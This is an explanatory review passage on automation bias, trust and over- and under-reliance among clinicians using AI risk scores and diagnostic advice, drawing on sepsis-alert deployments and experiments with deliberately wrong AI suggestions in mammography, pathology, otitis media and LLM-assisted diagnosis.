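# Clinician Trust and Automation Bias in the Use of AI Risk Scores

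## Risk scores, trust and automation bias

A clinical risk score is a number or category, computed from a patient's data, that estimates the chance of a specific outcome, such as heart failure, a suicide attempt, or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. Nurses can add up some older scores by hand. Newer ones come from statistical and machine-learning models that run inside a hospital's electronic health record and recalculate as new results arrive. With either kind, a doctor, nurse or pharmacist has to notice the score and decide what to do, so what happens to the patient depends on how the clinician uses the score as well as on its accuracy.

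Clinicians can rely on a risk score too much or too little. Over-reliance means following a score when it is wrong, including doing nothing because no alert came. Under-reliance means dismissing an accurate score or never looking at it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking it against other evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. A hospital cannot correct either error just by pushing staff towards the other. A blanket instruction to be sceptical will prevent some wrong alerts from doing harm, but it will also leave more accurate alerts unanswered.

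### From the health record to the clinician

The software uses a model to calculate a risk score from health record data such as age, diagnoses, vital signs and laboratory results. Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital, does this every five minutes, as Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Someone has to choose an alert threshold, the score at or above which the software notifies a clinician. The threshold turns a probability into a yes or a no. A risk score of 30% is not wrong just because the patient stays well, since seven in ten patients with that score should, but an alert or the absence of one can be wrong.

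Amusa and colleagues reviewed deployments published between 2010 and 2025 and sorted the ways hospitals deliver risk scores into five patterns. The most common is a pop-up window that blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. A passive display puts the score on a chart or dashboard, which interrupts nobody but is easy to miss. Worklists rank the patients above a threshold so that a pharmacy team, for example, can start with those at most risk of a drug reaction. Some alerts link directly to a set of recommended orders, and others go to a particular team as a page or message. The delivery method affects how easily reliance can be audited later, because the record can keep the click that a pop-up requires but may not show who read a score on a dashboard.

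Whether clinicians respond to an alert depends on more than its format. In a 2024 evaluation at the University of California, San Diego, a sepsis model called COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses through the health record, about 1.65 per nurse per month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly and usually accepted them. In a study published in 2019, Duke used the same kind of alert for an older early-warning score. It fired 175,357 times in twelve months, sometimes more than 100 times a day for one patient, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Amusa and colleagues attributed the poor response to low thresholds, which set off alerts for stable patients, and to a poor fit with nurses' work. That seems likely, although the two hospitals also differed in model, outcome and staff.

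### How often an alert is right

Four measures describe how well a score performs before any clinician uses it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome who do not trigger one. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that concern patients who have, or go on to have, the outcome. The fourth measure, AUROC, is explained below.

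Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and a score with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alert | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The PPV is 30 out of 125, or 24%. About three in four alerts are false despite the 90% specificity, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it nineteen to one and 10% of them trigger an alert. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same score, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would give 6 true alerts and 99 false ones, a PPV of about 6%.

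This arithmetic makes a high override rate hard to interpret. An override is a recorded decision to go against the score or dismiss the alert. A nurse who dismissed exactly the 95 false alerts in the table would have an override rate of 76% without making a mistake. The 86% rate at Duke is therefore evidence that the alert was burdensome, but it does not by itself show how much under-reliance there was. A clinician who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance will miss the 20 patients in the "No alert" row who have sepsis.

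AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Developers like AUROC because it summarises the model over every possible threshold, but that also limits its use to a ward. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed patients but cause more false alerts, and the AUROC would stay the same. Accuracy can also mislead. The score in the table is right for 885 patients in 1,000, while software that never alerted anyone would be right for 950.

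### Trust and reliance

Hospitals that want to know how a risk score is performing often ask staff whether they trust it, but this doesn't measure whether they use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that studies of AI still cite for its definitions, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for risk scores means how far a clinician's decisions change because of the score.

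Lee and See link trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". A nurse who trusts a sepsis score may still leave an alert unanswered while busy with another patient, and a doctor who distrusts the score may follow it because a protocol requires it.

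Lee and See discuss both too much and too little trust in automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In another of their examples, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They also require resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall with real differences in performance. Suppose a score works well on general wards and badly after surgery. A clinician who trusts it moderately in both places has about the right trust on average, but trusts it too little on the wards and too much after surgery. Calibrated reliance is the corresponding behaviour, in which clinicians follow the score more where it is more likely to be right and less where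 it is less likely to be right.

Two decades later, researchers still confuse trust with appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. People may report high trust in a system just because it often agrees with them. Someone who reports high trust may therefore still accept wrong advice, reject correct advice, or do both.

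### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, chiefly by Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and the psychologist Linda Skitka. *Automation bias*, a 1998 cockpit study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the definition that later work repeats. It used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These errors are of two kinds. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automation did not flag it, for example when no alert fires for a septic patient and nobody looks further. A commission error happens when people follow an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, for example by giving a patient antibiotics because of a false alert.

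Mosier and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights where both kinds of error were possible. Telling pilots they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this was a post hoc finding, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered confirming cues that had never appeared, which suggests that interviews after the event may be an unreliable way to reconstruct a clinician's reasoning.

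Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that measured the two errors. In it, 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch four gauges and report their position at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six.

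Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although the correct answer was on their screens, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

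The students who used the aid relied on it too much even though they underrated it, guessing that it was about 81% reliable when the true figure was 94%. A survey of their opinions would have suggested that they trusted it too little. It is less clear how far this result applies to clinicians. The students had no training as pilots, and they could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was guaranteed to be right. Doctors seldom have such an instrument at the bedside, so checking a sepsis alert takes far more work.

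Medical researchers were slow to take up the concept. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print 2012) searched several fields, with a focus on health care, for their review *Automation bias*, and kept 74 of 13,821 papers. They found that experience with the task, trust, self-confidence, workload and time pressure all affected how readily people accepted bad advice. Possible remedies included training people, holding them accountable, making advice less prominent on the screen, and giving information instead of instructions. Much of this rested on small and conflicting studies. For example, Kate Goddard's doctoral thesis, which presents the review at length, lists two experiments in which holding people accountable reduced errors and one in which it did not.

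Goddard's thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), also pools the four controlled studies that allowed a direct comparison. In three of them, participants read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). In four other studies, clinicians abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after using a system in 6% to 11% of cases. These studies are old, and some tested tools quite unlike a modern risk score. One of the latter four, for example, tested electronic reference sources that clinicians chose for themselves. Few of the healthcare studies reported how often the software was right. Still, a newer result falls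 within the 6% to 11% range. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports such reversals in about 7% of cases in an experiment with 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in an image.

### Why agreement with the score is not enough

A hospital can easily count how often its clinicians agree with the score, but clinics with the same agreement rate can differ in how often they decide correctly. Suppose a score gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Clinic A follows the 80 right answers and overrides the 20 wrong ones, so it agrees with the score 80% of the time and decides correctly in all 100 cases. Clinic B follows 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, so it also agrees 80% of the time. But it decides correctly in only 68 cases, the 64 where it followed a right answer and the 4 where it overrode a wrong one. If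 its staff had followed the score every time, they would have been correct in 80.

The same rate of agreement with an AI is compatible with a wide range of accuracy. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and a clinic follows 80 of its answers, *x* of which are right, then the clinic follows 80 − *x* wrong answers. The AI gives 20 wrong answers in total, so the clinic overrides the other *x* − 60. Its correct decisions are then *x* + (*x* − 60), or 2*x* − 60. Since *x* can lie anywhere between 60 and 80, the clinic may be right in as few as 60 cases or as many as 100. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their decisions can be right in anything from 33.3% to 100% of cases.

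Knowing which answers were right helps a good deal. Clinic B followed 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, so its staff were not telling them apart at all. But even this does not establish automation bias. Perhaps the clinicians in those 16 wrong cases had already reached the same wrong conclusion, and the score changed nothing. To find out, one needs to know what they thought before they saw it. Suppose that Clinic B had written this down:

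| First judgement | Score | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 kept their own answer | 6 switched to the score (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | 24 switched to the score | 16 kept their own answer (under-reliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 10 |

Only the two middle rows help measure reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, one cannot infer reliance from the outcome when the first judgement and the advice agree. When the first judgement was right and the score was wrong, the clinician switched in 6 of 10 cases, which gives an over-reliance rate of 60%. When the first judgement was wrong and the score was right, the clinician did not switch in 16 of 40 cases, which gives an under-reliance rate of 40%. Many papers report the complements of these two rates, called relative self-reliance (here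 40%) and relative AI reliance (60%), respectively.

The same totals could come from a clinic with an over-reliance rate of 0 out of 4, if its clinicians had made all 16 of the score's mistakes themselves before seeing it. The table also shows that the score helped Clinic B considerably. Its clinicians were right in 50 cases on their own and in 68 with the score, although they would have done better still by always following it. Clinicians who switch from a right answer to a wrong one are not always being careless. Someone who is right half the time and knows that the score is right four times in five has a decent reason to follow it when there is no other evidence, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a right answer.

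Published rates of over-reliance depend on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 studies ignored the first judgement and counted every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which for Clinic B would give 16 out of 20, or 80%. Another 10 used the stricter measure. The older medical studies report reversals as a share of all cases, which would give Clinic B a rate of only 6%. Goddard's own experiment shows how much the denominator matters. Twenty-six general practitioners answered 520 prescribing questions, first alone and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time, and they switched from right to wrong in 5.2% of cases, about 27. But wrong advice appeared in only 156 cases, and the doctors' first answers were right about half the time, so they could have made such a switch in roughly 80 cases. On that rough estimate, they did so in about a third of them.

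Risk scores shown as percentages need a different measure, called the weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves from their first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. A doctor who first puts the risk of sepsis at 10%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 25% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Like the table, this measure fails when the first estimate equals the score, because the divisor is then zero.

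All of these measures depend on conditions that researchers can arrange in a laboratory but often not on a ward. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states two of them: the person can form their own prediction, and they consult the AI before deciding. On a ward, a pop-up may be the first thing that makes a nurse think of sepsis, so there is no earlier judgement to compare. A score on a dashboard may also go unread. Routine records seldom contain a judgement made before the score appeared, so researchers using hospital data have to estimate it indirectly.

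## Experiments in which the AI is wrong on purpose

Researchers can get the missing first judgement by setting up the decision themselves. They collect cases with known answers, such as old X-rays or written patient histories, and show them to clinicians along with advice that seems to come from an AI. They make some of the advice wrong on purpose and count how often clinicians accept it.

That count needs a baseline, since clinicians also make mistakes on their own. The best baseline is the accuracy of the same clinicians on the same cases without advice. Many experiments only compare cases that had wrong advice with cases that had right advice. This exaggerates the harm of wrong advice, because the gap also includes the accuracy gained from right advice.

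### Two experiments from 2023

In an often-cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide on the next step. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

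Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The experiment did not include a reading without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 12 mammograms these radiologists would have misjudged unaided.

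A team led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. Some predictions came from a standard model, while others were systematically biased, meaning their errors followed a pattern.

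AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians were 73% accurate on their own, 75.9% accurate with standard AI predictions and 61.7% accurate with biased ones. Standard predictions therefore raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while biased ones lowered it by 11.3. On those figures, the clinicians would have done better without the AI if more than about a fifth of its predictions had been biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

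Jabbour's team also tested a popular safeguard by showing some clinicians an image-based explanation of each prediction. The Hospitalist reports 226 clinicians with explanations and 231 without, but AuntMinnieEurope reports 572 participants in total. When predictions were biased, clinicians who saw explanations were 63.9% accurate, not significantly better than the 61.7% for those who did not.

### Separating the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the case

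Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 11 points in Jabbour's experiment, while Dratsch and colleagues found gaps of 37 to 60 points. The two experiments differed in both task and baseline, and a Swedish experiment shows how much the baseline can matter. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums. They had 30 seconds per image to decide whether the ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. They then assessed the same images in a new order, this time with probabilities from an invented AI that was wrong about three of the images.

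| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 images where the AI was right | 67% | 83% | +16 points |
| 3 images where the AI was wrong | 41% | 25% | −16 points |
| Gap between the two sets | 26 points | 58 points | |

The "With AI" column alone shows a gap of 58 points, similar to the gap for inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study. Of those points, 26 existed before the AI was introduced because the three images were harder, 16 came from good advice on the other images, and only 16 were harm from bad advice. The mammography gap may divide differently, but not all 60 of its points can be attributed to harm from the AI.

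Even so, a 16-point drop is serious for people who started at 41% accuracy. Participants first gave the right answer in 322 of the 777 assessments where the AI was wrong, then abandoned it in 174 of those 322, an over-reliance rate of 54% by the stricter measure. Some participants may simply have changed their minds about a difficult image, and three images are a small basis for any estimate.

A mammography experiment also included an unaided baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the results of this pilot study, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers assessed mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas and scores them. The tool made its own mistakes, missing the cancer in 14 of the 60 cases analysed and flagging something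 harmless in another 14.

Readers made many omission errors on the cancers that the tool missed, and their median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. They also scrutinized these images slightly less, with eye-tracking cameras recording 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 in the unaided round. The tool's false alarms did not reduce their accuracy, as they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it had flagged, up from 21% without it.

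Chen's team suggests that readers may dismiss false alarms, and therefore wants vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Another possibility is that the readers had just become less willing to recall patients in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women whatever the tool displayed. The eye-tracking results suggest instead that unmarked images reassured the readers, but the differences were small. If so, this matters for risk scores, because clinicians see no alert for any patient below the threshold, just as the readers saw no mark on those images.

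The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which had a reversal rate of about 7%, also used a working model that made its own errors. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with the AI's estimates on screen. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one form of DNA sequencing needs.

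In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 created one. Yet the experts' estimates became more accurate on average across the same assessments, with mean error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time limit. A risk score with an alert threshold could likewise improve average accuracy while causing more harmful reversals than helpful ones. Some of the 38 harmful reversals might have happened without the AI, since estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and nobody made a second unaided estimate for comparison.

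### From a wrong score to a wrong treatment

A clinician can read the evidence correctly and still choose a treatment that fits the AI's mistake. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, looked for this in 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast cases described only in text, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. About half the estimates each resident saw were wrong, and the wrong ones differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. For each case, the residents assigned a BI-RADS score and chose a plan, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

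Residents chose the right plan in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was wrong. The share of correct BI-RADS scores fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that drop was not statistically significant. When the estimate was wrong but residents still scored the case correctly, 19.4% of their plans followed the AI's error. Residents gave a wrong score but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of assessments.

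Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say the residents in the 19.4% altered their plans. That goes slightly beyond the data, because each resident answered only once, after seeing the estimate, and some may have favoured the wrong plan from the start. The imbalance between the two combinations still suggests that the AI influenced residents' plans more than their interpretation of the findings.

The residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones, but they still followed the AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, also reports that participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but accepted half of them.

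Unlike the participants in these experiments, doctors on a ward see what happens to their patients, so they might notice when a tool is bad. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 people who described themselves as doctors on an online survey platform. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the participant saw whether the patient recovered.

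In one experiment with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Participants gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "high" but only 56% of those labeled "low", so they withheld an effective drug from many patients for no good reason. At the end, they rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

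The participants' treatment decisions made the labels look accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would recover, because more of the "high" patients got the drug. To notice that the labels were useless, participants had to compare "high" and "low" patients separately among the treated and the untreated. A hospital can make the same mistake if it judges a risk score by outcomes that treatment has already changed.

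This cannot be the whole explanation. In the other experiment, with 118 participants, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so recovery rates did not support the labels. Participants still treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for "high" patients and 47.2 for "low" ones, when the correct rating was 0.

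Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the participants knew nothing about the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This explains the ratings of the first few patients better than the final ratings, which came after 60 outcomes. The experiments also lacked a group that saw the same labels from a human source and a group that saw no labels, so they cannot show that people defer to an AI in particular. In an older chest X-ray experiment, *Do as AI say* (2021), human experts wrote all the advice and the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses worse whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general willingness to accept advice.

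### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians make fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong, but that could be because they resist bad advice or because they know more to begin with. The three experiments below report accuracy by experience.

| Experiment | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Right advice, then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
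| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues (choice of plan) | Right advice, then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Hedman and colleagues | No advice, then wrong advice on the same images | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |

The study of breast-imaging residents gives the strongest evidence that training protects people from wrong AI estimates. Among residents in their first three years, accuracy fell by 32 points overall, and on cancers it fell from 92% to 48% when the AI underestimated the risk. Accuracy hardly changed among residents in years four and five, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They are unlikely to be more resistant than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study, however, and the task probably explains the difference. The residents read written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates were far off, so someone who knew the subject could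 easily see the conflict. Each group also had only ten residents.

In the eardrum experiment, by contrast, doctors with at least 11 years of experience lost 20 points of accuracy when the advice was wrong, slightly more than the 18 points that students lost. The doctors still finished with higher accuracy because they had started higher. Hedman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the AI misled less experienced doctors more often. On their index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means that the AI led clinicians into error, the most experienced doctors scored 0.9 and the least experienced 1.2. The experiment used only three images, too few to determine which description is better.

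Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the field moved less towards the AI's estimates. They point out that this could also lead experts to ignore good advice, so those who rely less on the AI aren't necessarily better at judging when to rely on it. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports 62.5% accuracy when an AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. The potential benefit was greatest for inexperienced clinicians.

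Medical training seems to offer little protection against the AI's errors when that training isn't relevant to the case. Doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues made the same mistakes as anonymous internet users had in earlier runs. Taken together, these results suggest that experience helps mainly when it lets clinicians work out the answer themselves. If so, a senior doctor may be nearly as likely as a junior one to be misled by a score that predicts something neither can judge at the bedside.

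### Time pressure and explanations

There is less evidence on time pressure. An editorial on Jabbour's experiment warned that the usual rush of clinical work would probably make errors worse, but of these studies, only Rosbach and colleagues varied the time available, by putting a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The rate of harmful reversals was 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown.

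The countdown did change how far people moved their estimates. On a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, the experts' average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. When they abandoned a correct answer under time pressure, their new estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. Each of those two averages comes from 19 cases. A countdown on a single image also poorly reproduces the time pressure in a clinic, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

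More experiments have looked at whether explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors, and the results are discouraging. Jabbour's team found no significant benefit. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the mammography system could display a heatmap over the image, and radiologists still followed the system's wrong suggestions. We can't tell whether the heatmap made any difference, because the study had no comparison group for it.

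Eye-tracking gives one clue to why explanations may fail. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) recorded where doctors looked while an AI recommended treatment for simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, averaging 960 fixations compared with 700 when it was safe. But they did not look more at the explanations, and they did not return to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. Only 19 of the 38 doctors provided usable eye-tracking data.

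Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024), a systematic review, found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. Greater trust is useful only if the AI is reliable, and an explanation that makes every prediction more convincing also makes the wrong ones more convincing. Jabbour, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, says clinicians need better explanation tools that they can understand. These experiments don't rule out that such tools would help, because they tested only a few kinds of display.

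### From the experiment to the ward

The planted errors affected 14% of the eardrums, 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the text cases. Critics often call these rates unrealistically high, but a risk score's error rate depends on whether there is an alert. In the earlier sepsis example with a PPV of 24%, 76% of alerts were false, a higher error rate than in any of these three experiments. Among the 875 patients without an alert, only 20 (about 2%) had sepsis.

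This difference could bias the results in either direction. Participants who see a wrong answer in every third case have a fair chance of noticing that the AI is unreliable. A nurse has very little chance of noticing this if the absence of an alert is misleading for only one in 44 patients, so experiments may underestimate omission errors on a ward. But hospital staff who see false alerts every day may learn to dismiss all alerts, including correct ones, and an hour-long experiment will not detect that habit.

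Experiments also remove much of what a clinician would use to check the AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a survey-based simulation with 231 doctors, gave participants only the patient's age and main symptoms with each X-ray. On a ward they could have examined the patient, read the notes or ordered another test. Participants may also take less care because no patient is at risk, a possibility Rosbach and colleagues raise about their own pathologists. Both the missing information and the lack of risk would tend to exaggerate over-reliance. However, real wards have distractions too, and doctors there may not have time to look at the extra information.

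The experiments above also gave doctors no colleagues to consult. General practice trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), thought that limited access to colleagues made doctors more likely to accept an AI's suggestions without enough checking. Festor and colleagues let doctors request a senior or second opinion. Their 38 intensive-care doctors entered a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommended doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to deliver it.

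The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure rises to 92% if one assumes that a senior colleague would have caught the errors whenever doctors asked for help, but the increase was not statistically significant. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%, which may be how less experienced staff make up for what they don't know. However, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted the AI's unsafe dose when the nurse argued for it. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

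These doctors did much better than the radiologists in the mammography study, but the realistic setting is only one possible reason. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2025) describes a pilot in which doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' safe and unsafe ratings. The researchers had also told participants that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, and they set no time limit. More doctors might have missed a subtler error from a system with official approval.

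Other studies confirm that clinicians do not always rely too heavily on AI. In a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and followed right advice more than wrong advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined breast screening in which a second reader reviews a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

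The best check on the mammography experiments is a trial in real patients. MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, compared AI-supported screening with the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This result would be hard to explain if the AI had been wrong as often as in the experiments and radiologists had followed its errors as often as the laboratory figures might suggest. Some women may still have had a cancer missed because the AI gave it a low score. A trial that compares totals cannot identify them, because the extra cancers found in other women would more than offset the missed ones.

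## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

An obvious way to reduce over-reliance is to teach clinicians how AI goes wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in physicians who had already had such teaching. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what these models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

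Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

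Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong advice. Some of that loss comes from not having correct advice, which the comparison group had on the same cases.

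Twenty hours of training does not make physicians immune to over-reliance. But the trial cannot show whether training reduces it, because every participant had taken the course. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the course to a random half of the physicians, then give all of them the same mixture of right and wrong advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 physicians, cannot measure the effect either, because all its participants had also had AI training.

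### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a nudge, which is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone got wrong advice in three of the six cases, and a randomly selected half also saw the nudge.

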